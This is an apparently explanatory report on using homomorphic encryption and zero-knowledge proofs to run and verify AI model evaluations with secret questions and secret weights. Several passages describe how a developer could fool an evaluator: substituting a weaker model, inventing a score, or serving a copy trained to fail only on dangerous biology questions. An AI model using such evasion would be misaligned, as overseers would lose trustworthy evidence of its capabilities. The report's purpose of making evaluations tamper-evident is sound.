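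Each rescaling shrinks the ciphertext's modulus, the number at which its arithmetic wraps around. A ciphertext's remaining levels are the number of multiplications it can still go through in sequence. A user who knows how many levels a task requires can choose a large enough modulus at the start and skip bootstrapping.

TFHE is designed for fast bootstrapping. Each refresh can also apply a small lookup table to the message, which lets it compute an operation such as "and".

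### Ciphertext sizes

Strand and colleagues conclude that very large ciphertexts limit the practical use of FHE. In the original TFHE software, for example, a ciphertext typically has 631 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 2.5 kilobytes for one encrypted bit. An encrypted 1,000-character question would take about 20 megabytes. The sender can shrink this greatly by sending a short seed in place of the random numbers it generates, but the server must still store and process the full-sized ciphertexts.

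CKKS uses space more efficiently when its ciphertexts are full. One setting in *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues, 2026) uses two polynomials with 32,768 coefficients each, which take up 262 kilobytes for each 32-bit piece of the modulus. Leaving room for one more multiplication requires at least two pieces. With two, the ciphertext is about half a megabyte and holds 16,384 values, or 32 bytes per value. A higher-precision setting with 23 levels remaining has polynomials four times as long and needs about 24 pieces, which comes to around 50 megabytes if each piece takes 64 bits.

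### Bootstrapping times

Bootstrapping is the slowest operation in FHE, but it has become much faster. In 2011 an implementation of Gentry's original scheme had a 2.3-gigabyte public key and took 30 minutes to refresh one ciphertext. By the late 2010s, the TFHE library (*Fast Fully Homomorphic Encryption Library over the Torus*) took about 13 milliseconds to evaluate one operation on two bits and refresh the result. The following figures come from two November 2026 papers, one by Agulló-Domingo and colleagues on graphics processors (GPUs) and the other, *TUTTI* by Köstler and Guimarães, on ordinary processors.

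| Method | Hardware | Values refreshed together | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE | NVIDIA H100 GPU | 1 bit | 0.8 ms |
| TFHE | 32 processor threads | 1 four-bit number | 7.3 ms |
| CKKS (TUTTI) | 32 processor threads | 1 decimal number | 4.6 ms |
| CKKS (conventional) | 1 processor core | 32,768 decimal numbers | About 9 s |
| CKKS (Agulló-Domingo) | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 16,384 decimal numbers | 4.8 ms |

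The fastest CKKS result has only about seven bits of precision and leaves one level, so the server can do one multiplication before it has to refresh again. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite another system that takes 14.5 milliseconds on a single, more powerful GPU but gives about 20 bits of precision and leaves 18 levels, which is probably more useful for long calculations. BGV and BFV have their own, slower refresh procedures, and Köstler and Guimarães note that it is now faster to convert BFV ciphertexts to CKKS and refresh them there.

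The GPU takes 4.8 milliseconds to refresh 16,384 values, or about 3.4 million values a second. One core of an ordinary processor can do billions of unencrypted multiplications in a second. The gap is tolerable for adding up 200 marks, but it matters a great deal for a language model, which does billions of multiplications for every word it generates.

### Who can read the answer

FHE hides data from whoever does the computation, but whoever has the secret key can read the result. Microsoft uses homomorphic encryption this way in its Edge browser's password checker, according to Strand and colleagues. The browser sends an encrypted password, and Microsoft checks it against a database of leaked passwords without seeing the password or showing the user the database. Only the user's browser can decrypt the answer.

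In the biology test, the institute would have the key. It would encrypt the 200 questions, the developer would run its model on them, and the institute would decrypt the answers. The developer would see neither the questions nor the answers, so it couldn't check the institute's marking or learn that its model had written a usable weapon recipe. If the developer had the key, it could read the questions. The minister's office only wants the score, but if it had the key, it could read everything else too. The institute and the developer could instead split the key, as the three rival developers did, and decrypt only the total. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) describes a way to do this for BFV and related schemes.

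The developer also needs the result to reveal nothing about its model beyond the answers. In the toy integer scheme, the product of the first two ciphertexts has a noise of 88, while their sum has a noise of 19. A key holder who knows the original noises, 11 and 8, can tell which calculation the server did. A scheme has circuit privacy if its results hide the computation that produced them, and the usual method is to add much larger random noise at the end. Strand and colleagues consider circuit privacy relatively easy to achieve. But even with it, the institute can still learn about the model from the answers themselves, as any customer can.

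The institute must also be careful about what it reveals after decrypting. Suppose the developer in the toy example returns slightly altered copies of 37,048 and learns each time whether the result decrypts to 1 or 0. Adding an even number up to 488 leaves the bit unchanged, but adding 490 or subtracting 512 flips it. These two points are 1,002 apart, which nearly reveals the secret key, 1,001. With a real key, the developer could find the points by repeatedly halving the search range. The institute could therefore leak information even by complaining that particular answers look garbled.

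CKKS has a related weakness because its decrypted results still contain noise. An attacker who sees the exact decrypted value and its ciphertext can write a linear equation for the secret key with no unknown error, and enough of these equations reveal the key. Before publishing CKKS results, the institute should round them coarsely enough, or add enough fresh noise, to hide the original noise.

### Proving that the computation was right

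Strand and colleagues point out that FHE offers no protection against a party that deliberately computes the wrong thing. The developer could run a weaker model on the encrypted questions instead of its new one. If the agreed output is only a total score, the developer could ignore the questions, encrypt a score of 60 with the institute's public key and send that back. The result would decrypt normally, and a scheme with circuit privacy would make it even harder to tell from an honest one.

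Outsiders can also alter results without the key. Adding 1 to the ciphertext 37,048 gives 37,049, whose noise is 12, so the encrypted bit changes from 1 to 0. Gentry notes that any scheme allowing useful computation on ciphertexts fails the strictest standard definition of security, which requires that nobody can change a ciphertext in a meaningful way. A signature from the developer would expose such tampering, but not cheating by the developer itself.

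The institute could mix in easy questions that any capable model should answer correctly. The developer couldn't tell which ones they were, so the institute would probably notice if the developer made up answers or skipped part of the test. It wouldn't notice a substitute model that answered the easy questions correctly and failed the dangerous ones. An auditor with the weights could repeat the computation and compare the results, but the developer wants to keep the weights secret. Without such an auditor, the institute needs either a zero-knowledge proof that the developer applied the agreed model to the encrypted questions or an enclave whose attestation shows which program ran. The proof adds more computation to an already slow process.

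## Running a model on encrypted test questions

Researchers have run complete language models with up to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) on encrypted text. They mostly intended this for customers who send private prompts to a cloud service, but the biology test could work the same way, with the institute holding the key. The institute splits each question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. It encrypts these lists with CKKS and sends them to the developer, along with the public material for multiplication and bootstrapping. The developer runs its model on the encrypted lists, with the weights unencrypted on its own servers, and returns the encrypted answers.

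The developer learns how many questions there are, how long each one is and how many tokens it has to generate, because these determine which operations it carries out. The institute can pad the questions to hide their lengths. The institute learns the model's answers and usually its general design, but not the weights.

The institute has to trust the developer to run the agreed model. The developer's staff and misuse filters can't read the prompts or the answers, so the developer also has to trust the institute to ask only the agreed kind of question.

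Converting tokens into numbers is harder when the weights are secret, because the conversion table is part of the weights. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, the table has about 525 million entries. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose open-source system Themis runs Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts, have the client do the conversion and don't try to protect the weights. A developer with secret weights could instead do the conversion under encryption. For each token, the institute would encrypt a list with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, and the developer would multiply the encrypted list by the table. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses this method for the tokens that the model generates.

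### Turning a transformer into polynomials

Nearly all language models are transformers, which mostly multiply lists of numbers by matrices of weights. CKKS can do this, but three other operations in a transformer need exponentials, division or square roots. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Normalisation rescales a list to a standard size. An activation function such as SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

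The developer has to replace these operations with polynomials, which are accurate only over a limited range. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates eˣ well at x = 1, where it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, but at x = −5 it gives −12.3 instead of 0.007. A polynomial of higher degree can cover a wider range but needs more multiplications.

Several systems keep the range narrow by computing softmax on scaled-down scores and then undoing the scaling. Suppose the scores are 4 and 0. Dividing both by 4 gives 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 2.72 and 1. Squaring these and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 0.881 and 0.119, which is the softmax of 2 and 0. Repeating this step gives 0.982 and 0.018, the softmax of 4 and 0. Fan and colleagues use two rounds in most of the model's 32 layers and five in the last. Each round's division needs its own polynomial.

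A few values inside a language model tend to be far larger than the rest, and the polynomials have to work over a range that includes them. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) shrinks these values without retraining the model. It adds extra tokens before the prompt to absorb some of the extremes, and rotates the model's internal vectors to spread large values over several positions. For example, rotating the pair (8, 0) by 45 degrees gives (5.7, 5.7). The developer can build these rotations into the weights in advance without changing the model's output.

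Fan and colleagues set their ranges using ordinary text and warn that other inputs could fall outside them. Biology questions full of chemical names or genetic sequences seem more likely than most to do so.

All these polynomials make the computation very deep. In Fan and colleagues' version of Llama-3-8B, their depths add up to 1,290 multiplications, whereas a ciphertext in Kanpak and Unat's system can go through only 13 before it needs bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. It needs 1,072 bootstraps for each token it generates, and these take nearly three quarters of the running time.

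A model also has to run through all its layers again for every token it writes. Ordinary servers keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so each pass processes only the newest token. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) built an encrypted version of this cache in *Cachemir*. Each ciphertext has room for 32,768 values, but one token in Llama-3-8B fills only 4,096. Cachemir fills the remaining space with copies of those values, which lets one operation replace several.

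After each pass, either the server or the client has to choose the next token. Kanpak and Unat's server does this under encryption, so the client can go offline. They found that letting the client choose would save only 2.2% of the server's time. But an institute could easily stay online and choose the tokens itself, which would let it stop the run when an answer was complete. Otherwise the developer, which can't read the output, has to keep generating up to the agreed maximum.

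### Measured times and memory

Encrypted inference has become much faster. *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Inference via GPU-Accelerated Fully Homomorphic Encryption* reports running GPT-2 over 150 times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor. In 2025, the THOR system took 602 seconds to run BERT-base, a small model often used to classify text, on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running THOR's program in 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU.

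Times for generating text are less certain, because estimates for the same method on the same type of GPU can differ by a factor of five. Yu, Soto and colleagues report that Cachemir takes 97 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on one A100. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, rebuilt Cachemir in their own software and got 8.2 minutes on an A100. Both teams added up the timings of separate parts, and three people worked on both papers.

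| Source | Model | Encrypted input | GPUs | Time for prompt | Time per new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 15.0 s | Writes no text |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 s | Not reported |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 8 H100s | 25.3 s | Not reported |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s | Not reported |
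| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues' Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | 512 tokens in all | 1 A100 | Not listed | 97 s |
| Yu and colleagues' ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | 512 tokens in all | 1 A100 | Not listed | 311 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 32 tokens | 1 H100 | 4,630 s | 544 s |

GPT-2 small looks out of place because it is by far the smallest model here that generates text. One reason is that each bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds in Kanpak and Unat's system, compared with 19 milliseconds in You and colleagues' system on the same type of GPU.

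Running a model on encrypted data also takes more memory. *AEGIS* (2026) attributes the increase to the encrypted values, the keys for operating on them, and weights the developer has converted in advance into the form CKKS requires. Llama-3-8B's weights normally take up about 16 gigabytes. In Cachemir, the converted weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the cache adds about 17 gigabytes for every 1,024 tokens. *Cerium* (2025) treats encrypted Llama-3-8B as a terabyte-scale workload. Fan and colleagues kept their run within 58.9 gibibytes on one GPU by converting weights during the run and reusing each converted piece.

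### Mixed methods and dedicated chips

ROSETTA saves time by combining two FHE schemes, CKKS and TFHE. CKKS works best on thousands of values at once, but the division in softmax acts on a single sum. ROSETTA moves that division to TFHE, which can look up the result in a table. In one test, this cut the time for a softmax from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds.

Other systems combine homomorphic encryption with MPC, so the client and server exchange messages throughout the run. Fan and colleagues, like the Cachemir team, avoid this approach because it needs heavy communication or extra parties that promise not to collude. Such hybrids may suit evaluations better than consumer use, because an institute, unlike a customer with a phone, could dedicate servers and a fast connection to the test.

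*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) cites PermLLM, which aims for private inference within three seconds over a long-distance network, and SMASH, which is designed to withstand participants who break the protocol. Even that kind of protection wouldn't by itself stop a developer from entering the wrong model's weights at the start.

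Intel has built Heracles, a dedicated chip for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), and demonstrated it at a chip conference in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, it does FHE arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel Xeon processor. Its advantage over GPUs is probably much smaller, because the Cachemir team found that a GPU sped up most encrypted operations by a factor of 100 to 1,000. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept and describes a demonstration that checked a digital vote. Neither article reports how long the chip takes to run a language model.

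### The cost of 500 questions

Based on Park and colleagues' timings, a benchmark of 500 questions with 200-token answers would take roughly 39 days on one machine with eight GPUs, or 7,400 GPU-hours. Processing the questions takes 500 × 85 = 42,500 seconds, and generating 100,000 tokens at 33 seconds each takes 3.3 million seconds. At an assumed 50 cents per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $3,700. Because the questions are independent, 500 such machines could finish in under two hours. This estimate assumes that each question has at most 128 secret tokens and that the time per token stays constant as the answer grows.

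Without encryption, one of the same GPUs could generate a token in about 14 milliseconds, the time it takes to read 14 gigabytes of weights from its memory. Even answering one question at a time, it would finish the benchmark in about 23 minutes. The encrypted run uses roughly 19,000 times as much GPU time. *SoK*, a survey of 20 systems by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), also puts the gap at about four orders of magnitude.

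A government could afford $3,700, but frontier models are much larger than Llama-2-7B. Kanpak and Unat's formula gives 15,668 bootstraps per token for Llama-3-70B. Bootstrapping would take 1.6 hours per token at Kanpak and Unat's speed, or about five minutes at You and colleagues' speed. Many large models also save computation by sending each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Under encryption, the developer couldn't see which sub-networks to use for each token, so it would have to run them all.

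### Which tests fit

Multiple-choice tests fit best because the model produces only one token per question. At the speeds reported by You and colleagues, 500 questions of 128 tokens each would take Llama-3-8B about 13 hours on one H100, or 3.5 hours on eight. The institute could leave its instructions and some harmless worked examples unencrypted, as Park and colleagues do with most of their 4,096 tokens.

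Small classifiers are practical too. Some developers use a classifier to block dangerous requests, and an institute could test one without revealing the requests it used. Running 500 requests through a classifier the size of BERT-base would take about two hours on one H100.

Another option is to encrypt only the marking. *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post by a self-described beginner in FHE, suggests that the model's owner encrypt its outputs, a program compute their accuracy, and the two sides jointly decrypt only the score. The post calls this impractical because every dataset needs its own program and every model needs new keys. However, marking 200 four-option questions takes only roughly 1,600 operations on bits, or about 20 seconds at the TFHE library's 13 milliseconds each. The developer would still read the questions, but wouldn't see the answer key or learn which questions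 the model got right. Unlike a hashmark, this protects even multiple-choice answers, because the developer can't check its guesses without the institute's help.

Running a model on encrypted questions is too slow for long reasoning. At 33 seconds per token, a model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering would need 3.8 days for one question. Adding hardware has a limited effect because each token depends on the ones before it. Using eight GPUs instead of one made Llama-3-8B less than four times faster (You et al.).

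This method is even less suitable for testing agents. The developer's servers can't carry out an encrypted command, so the institute would have to decrypt each command, run it on its own machines and send back the encrypted output. The model would then have to process that output, which could be thousands of tokens long. At 33 seconds per token, an agent that wrote a million tokens would take more than a year.

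### Checking which model ran

Kanpak and Unat, Fan and colleagues, Cachemir, and ROSETTA all assume that the server follows the protocol. But in an evaluation, the developer may want its model to look less dangerous than it is. It also has a reason to run a smaller model, because the full one is expensive to run.

Mixing 50 check questions in with 500 secret ones would increase the computation by about a tenth. The check questions would catch more substitute models if the institute had already asked them of the developer's public product and could compare the answers. However, a copy of the real model trained to fail only at biology would still pass.

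A zero-knowledge proof would expose that copy if the developer had committed to the real model in advance. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) describes work on proofs that an AI processor ran the promised computation, but gives no figure for how much computation such a proof would need for an encrypted language model. It would probably need too much to be practical, because it would have to cover the encrypted computation, which is thousands of times larger than the ordinary one.

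Running the encrypted computation inside an enclave that attests to a hash of the weights would add far less overhead. But an institute that trusts the enclave could decrypt the questions inside it and skip FHE. Using both makes sense mainly for questions that must stay secret even if someone breaks into the enclave.

### Changes to the answers

Polynomial approximations and noise from CKKS encryption can change a model's answers, though the average effect is often small. Cachemir's approximated version of Llama-3-8B scored 71.57% on a test of recognising paraphrases, compared with 71.32% for the original. ROSETTA raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 1.4% across four models.

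Running a model on encrypted questions can still change individual answers. Kanpak and Unat compared encrypted and ordinary runs of a very small model with random weights, using prompts of 13 different lengths. At one length, the first generated token was wrong. Such errors can occur when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, and one wrong token early in a long answer can change everything after it.

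Developers can check for this with little compute by running the polynomial version without encryption. When Fan and colleagues did so on eight short passages, perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79. That test leaves out the noise from encryption, so the two sides should also compare encrypted and ordinary answers to some public questions. Fifty multiple-choice questions would take about 80 minutes on one H100 at the speed reported by You and colleagues.

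Some systems change the model more drastically. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed encrypted the whole prompt and ran a standard model without retraining it or replacing parts of it. A score from a retrained model might not apply to the one the developer sells.

### What the answers reveal about the model

The institute could use the model's answers to train an imitation, but a few hundred short answers would be too few to train a good one. It would learn more if the developer returned the model's scores for every possible next token. Llama-3-8B computes 128,256 of these scores by multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by its last layer, a fixed matrix. With slightly more than 4,096 sets of scores, the institute could use linear algebra to find the length of that list and recover the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. The 500-question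 benchmark would produce 100,000 sets.

To prevent this, the developer can choose each token under encryption and return only that token. In *MOAI* (2026), finding the highest of Llama-3-8B's scores takes 2.5 seconds of GPU time, which adds little to the time each token already takes. For a multiple-choice test, the developer could return only the scores for the four answer letters.

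## Proving a benchmark score without revealing the model

Homomorphic encryption hides the institute's questions, but it gives no evidence of which model answered them. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the questions are public and the developer keeps its weights secret. The developer publishes a score with a zero-knowledge proof that a model with those weights achieved it, and anyone can check the proof.

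The system is meant to stop two kinds of cheating. A developer could invent a score, or it could earn a true score with one model and then sell access to another. South and colleagues imagine an AI version of the Volkswagen emissions case, in which a company fine-tunes a model for safety, which reduces its performance somewhat. The company reports the safety results for that model but serves the version it never fine-tuned.

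### Zero-knowledge proofs

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true. The proof must have three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover always convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, as with MPC, someone who knew only the statement could have made up indistinguishable messages.

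Schnorr's signature scheme contains a small example. Suppose a prover wants to show that it knows the private key d behind a public point X = dG. It picks a random k and sends R = kG, the verifier replies with a random number e, and the prover returns s = k + ed. The verifier checks that sG = R + eX, and a prover that knows d always passes. A prover that could answer two different values of e for the same R could also solve for d, as an attacker does when a signer reuses k, so a prover that doesn't know d can prepare for at most one e. The exchange reveals nothing about d, because anyone can produce a valid-looking record of it by choosing s and e first and setting R = sG − eX. If the prover computes e as a hash that includes R, as the signature scheme does, the verifier doesn't need to send anything.

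A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) does the same for much longer statements. "Succinct" means that the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means that it is a single message. "Argument" means that it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means that the prover must have the secret.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents the statement to be proved as an arithmetic circuit C with a public input x and a secret input w, called the witness. The prover shows that it knows a w for which C(x, w) = 0. For a benchmark question, x contains the question, the answer and a hash of the model's weights, and w contains the weights.

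### Turning a neural network into a circuit

South and colleagues use ezkl, an open-source toolkit that some of them develop. It reads a model in ONNX, a standard file format, and translates each operation into constraints, which are equations that the numbers in a correct run must satisfy. Constraints use whole numbers, so the toolkit scales and rounds every decimal, much as CKKS does. Rounding can change outputs by a few percent, but the developer can check the effect on the score before making any proofs.

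Four kinds of constraint are enough to check the model's computation. The first is for dot products. The prover writes down a running total, and each total must equal the previous one plus the next weight times the next input. The second covers running sums and products, and the third covers adding or multiplying two lists entry by entry. The fourth is a lookup, for functions that aren't simple arithmetic. For example, to check ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

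A circuit only has to check a result, which can be easier than computing it. Suppose the prover claims that the largest of 4, 9 and 7 is 9. The circuit subtracts 8 (one less than the claim) from each number to get −4, 1 and −1, then applies ReLU to get 0, 1 and 0. The claim is correct if every entry is 0 or 1 and at least one is 1. A claim of 7 would give 0, 3 and 1, which fails because 3 is greater than 1, and a claim of 10 would fail because it gives only zeros.

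### One check for every constraint

A language model's circuit has millions of constraints or more. The prover combines them into one equation between polynomials so that the verifier doesn't have to check every constraint.

Take a single artificial neuron with secret weights 2 and 3 and public inputs 1 and 4. The products are 2 and 12. The prover finds a polynomial for each column of numbers, whose value at t = 1 is the first entry and at t = 2 the second:

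| | t = 1 | t = 2 | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | A(t) = t + 1 |
| Inputs | 1 | 4 | B(t) = 3t − 2 |
| Products | 2 | 12 | C(t) = 10t − 8 |

If both products are right, A(t)B(t) − C(t) is zero at t = 1 and t = 2, so it must be a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2). Here it is 3t² − 9t + 6, which is 3(t − 1)(t − 2). The prover commits to A, C and the multiplier, 3. The verifier then picks a random t, say 7, and asks for the values at that point. A(7)B(7) − C(7) is 8 × 19 − 62 = 90, and 3(7 − 1)(7 − 2) is also 90.

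If the prover had claimed 13 for the second product, C(t) would be 11t − 9 and the left side would be 84. A different multiplier could have made the two sides equal only by luck, because the prover had to choose it before knowing t. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d values of t. A real system works modulo a prime and can pick t from about 2²⁵⁰ possibilities, so one random check is enough even with millions of rows.

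### Where elliptic curves come in

The prover has to fix its polynomials before it learns t, then reveal only their values at t. This requires a polynomial commitment. South and colleagues use the KZG scheme, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, which builds the commitment from elliptic curves.

Someone first picks a secret number τ, publishes the points G, τG, τ²G and so on, and deletes τ. The developer can then commit to A(t) = t + 1 by adding τG and G. The sum is A(τ)G, although the developer doesn't know τ. On the 19-point toy curve with τ = 5, the commitment is 6G = (16, 13). The commitment would still be a single point if the polynomial encoded a billion weights.

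To show that A(7) = 8, the developer uses the fact that A(t) − 8 is a multiple of t − 7. It divides one by the other to get a quotient Q(t), which in this small case is just 1, and sends Q(τ)G = G. The verifier needs to check that

A(τ) − 8 = (τ − 7)Q(τ),

or 6 − 8 = (5 − 7) × 1 in the toy case. But it has only curve points, and adding points can't multiply two hidden numbers. A pairing can do so once. It is a function e that takes two points and satisfies e(aG, bG) = e(G, G)^(ab), so the verifier checks that

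e(A(τ)G − 8G, G) = e(Q(τ)G, τG − 7G).

Only special curves have pairings that are both secure and fast enough to use, and P-256 is not one of them. On most of these curves, the pairing takes its two inputs from different groups of points.

Anyone who kept τ could forge proofs. To claim falsely that A(7) = 9, they would need a quotient q with 6 − 9 = (5 − 7)q modulo 19. This gives q = 11, so they would send 11G = (13, 10) and pass the check. Cryptographers call τ "toxic waste" for this reason. The system in the 2024 paper takes its points from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is secure as long as at least one contributor destroyed their part of the secret.

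Revealing values such as A(7) = 8 would also gradually give away the weights. A zero-knowledge system prevents this by mixing random numbers into the columns before it commits to them.

### Commitments built from hashes

Newer systems often replace the curve with hashes. The prover computes each polynomial's values at extra points and hashes each one. It then hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left. That last hash, the root of a Merkle tree, is the commitment. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen positions, along with the few other hashes it needs to recompute the root.

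Spot checks work because, with the extra points, changing any weight changes most of the list. The weights 2 and 3 extend to 2, 3, 4, 5. If the prover changes the second weight to 6, the list becomes 2, 6, 10, 14, which differs in three of the four places. The verifier also needs evidence that the values come from a low-degree polynomial, which the prover supplies by repeatedly folding the list in half.

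Hash-based systems need no secret τ and don't depend on discrete logarithms. They can also use small numbers, which are much faster to process than the roughly 250-bit numbers that pairing curves require. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a 31-bit prime. Sums inside a model can come close to that prime, so the circuit must prove bounds on them. Otherwise a cheating prover could use a wrong total with the right remainder modulo the prime.

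The drawback is that proofs grow from kilobytes to megabytes. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a curve-based commitment that needs neither pairings nor a secret τ, and produces proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each part of a layer.

### From separate answers to one attestation

South and colleagues' protocol has five steps:

1. The developer converts its model into a circuit and generates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
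2. It runs the model on the benchmark in the ordinary way and records each question and answer.
3. For each question, it proves that the recorded answer follows from the question and the secret weights. The circuit also hashes the weights, so every proof includes the value H(W).
4. It combines the proofs into one attestation of the score.
5. Later, anyone who has received an answer from the deployed model can challenge the developer to prove that answer too. The proof has to contain the same H(W).

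The hash ties everything together. Without it, the developer could even use a different model for each question.

The simplest way to combine the proofs is to put them all in one file. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the file is under 100 megabytes. Readers can calculate the score themselves and check for problems the developer didn't report, such as a face-recognition model working much better on white men than on anyone else. But the file contains all the model's answers, which a rival could use to train a copy.

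Alternatively, the developer can publish only the total score and one proof that all the separate proofs are valid and their answers add up to that score. This takes more computation, and someone has to audit the code that calculates the score. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) also uses a proof to verify other proofs, and the final proof stays the same size however many it combines.

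### Predict, then prove

Proving takes far longer than running the model, but the two steps can happen at different times. South and colleagues call this approach "predict, then prove". The developer returns the answer immediately and saves the inputs to the proof, which adds almost no overhead. It can then make the proof minutes later, or only if somebody asks for it.

If a provider swaps models often enough, random challenges are likely to catch it. If a cheaper model writes 5% of the answers, 60 random challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. The provider then fails that challenge unless the tested model would have given the same answer. Somebody has to pay for the proofs, and South and colleagues suggest rewarding users whose challenges expose cheating. A user who pays $10 per challenge and expects one in 100 to succeed would need a $1,000 reward to break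 even.

A late proof shows that the provider has weights with the right hash that produce this answer, but not that it used them at the time. This seems to weaken the evidence only slightly, because a provider that can't predict the challenges gains little from using a different model whose answers have to match anyway.

### What it cost in 2024

South and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to produce one proof for each of several kinds of model. They used CPUs with up to a terabyte of memory, and no GPUs.

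| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 1.9 MB | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 0.7 MB | 219 GB |

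The computing resources a proof needs depend on the number of operations, not parameters. NanoGPT, a small transformer, has a quarter of the image generator's parameters but nearly five times as many constraints. South and colleagues found that the proving key was the main limit, because it has to fit in memory.

One experiment ran nanoGPT, a model with 250,000 parameters, on a sample of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each token needs its own proof, so a 100-token solution would take 77 hours to prove on one machine, though several machines could prove different tokens at the same time. A model this small would presumably solve almost none of the problems, so the experiment showed only that the method can handle a language model.

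### Larger language models

Proof times for larger models were still discouraging in 2025. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B with ZKTorch, a general-purpose compiler. It also cites zkLLM, a system designed for language models, which took 986 seconds to commit to Llama-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. It repeats an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens at that rate would take 18 days.

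That estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes a separate pass for each token. A model has to write its answer one token at a time, but once the answer exists, a transformer can process the whole text in one pass, so a single proof can cover every token.

Most of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. To check that matrices P and Q multiply to give S, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether P(Qr) = Sr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product. zkLLM and Sable use the sumcheck protocol, which applies a similar random test to matrices the verifier can't see.

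In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a zkSNARK system built with outside cryptographers. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU.

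| System | Model | Text in one proof | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama-2-7B | 1 token | 2,646 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One pass | 388 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 small | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s, in batches of 24 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |

The zkLLM figure is from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the DeepProve figure, on 32 processor threads, is from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents another system for GPT-2. According to Solberg, it takes about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

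*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the other resource requirements. The developer commits to the weights once, which takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.8 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

At these speeds, proving a model's answers to 200 multiple-choice questions would take about half an hour on one H100, and checking them would take about an hour on a 24-thread processor. Long answers are also feasible, unlike with homomorphic encryption. Sable proves 16,384 tokens, enough for a model to reason at length before answering, in 398 seconds.

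Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals some values from inside the model. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, or audits by people the developer already trusts with some of its secrets. Its proof for 4,096 tokens is also large, at 135 mebibytes.

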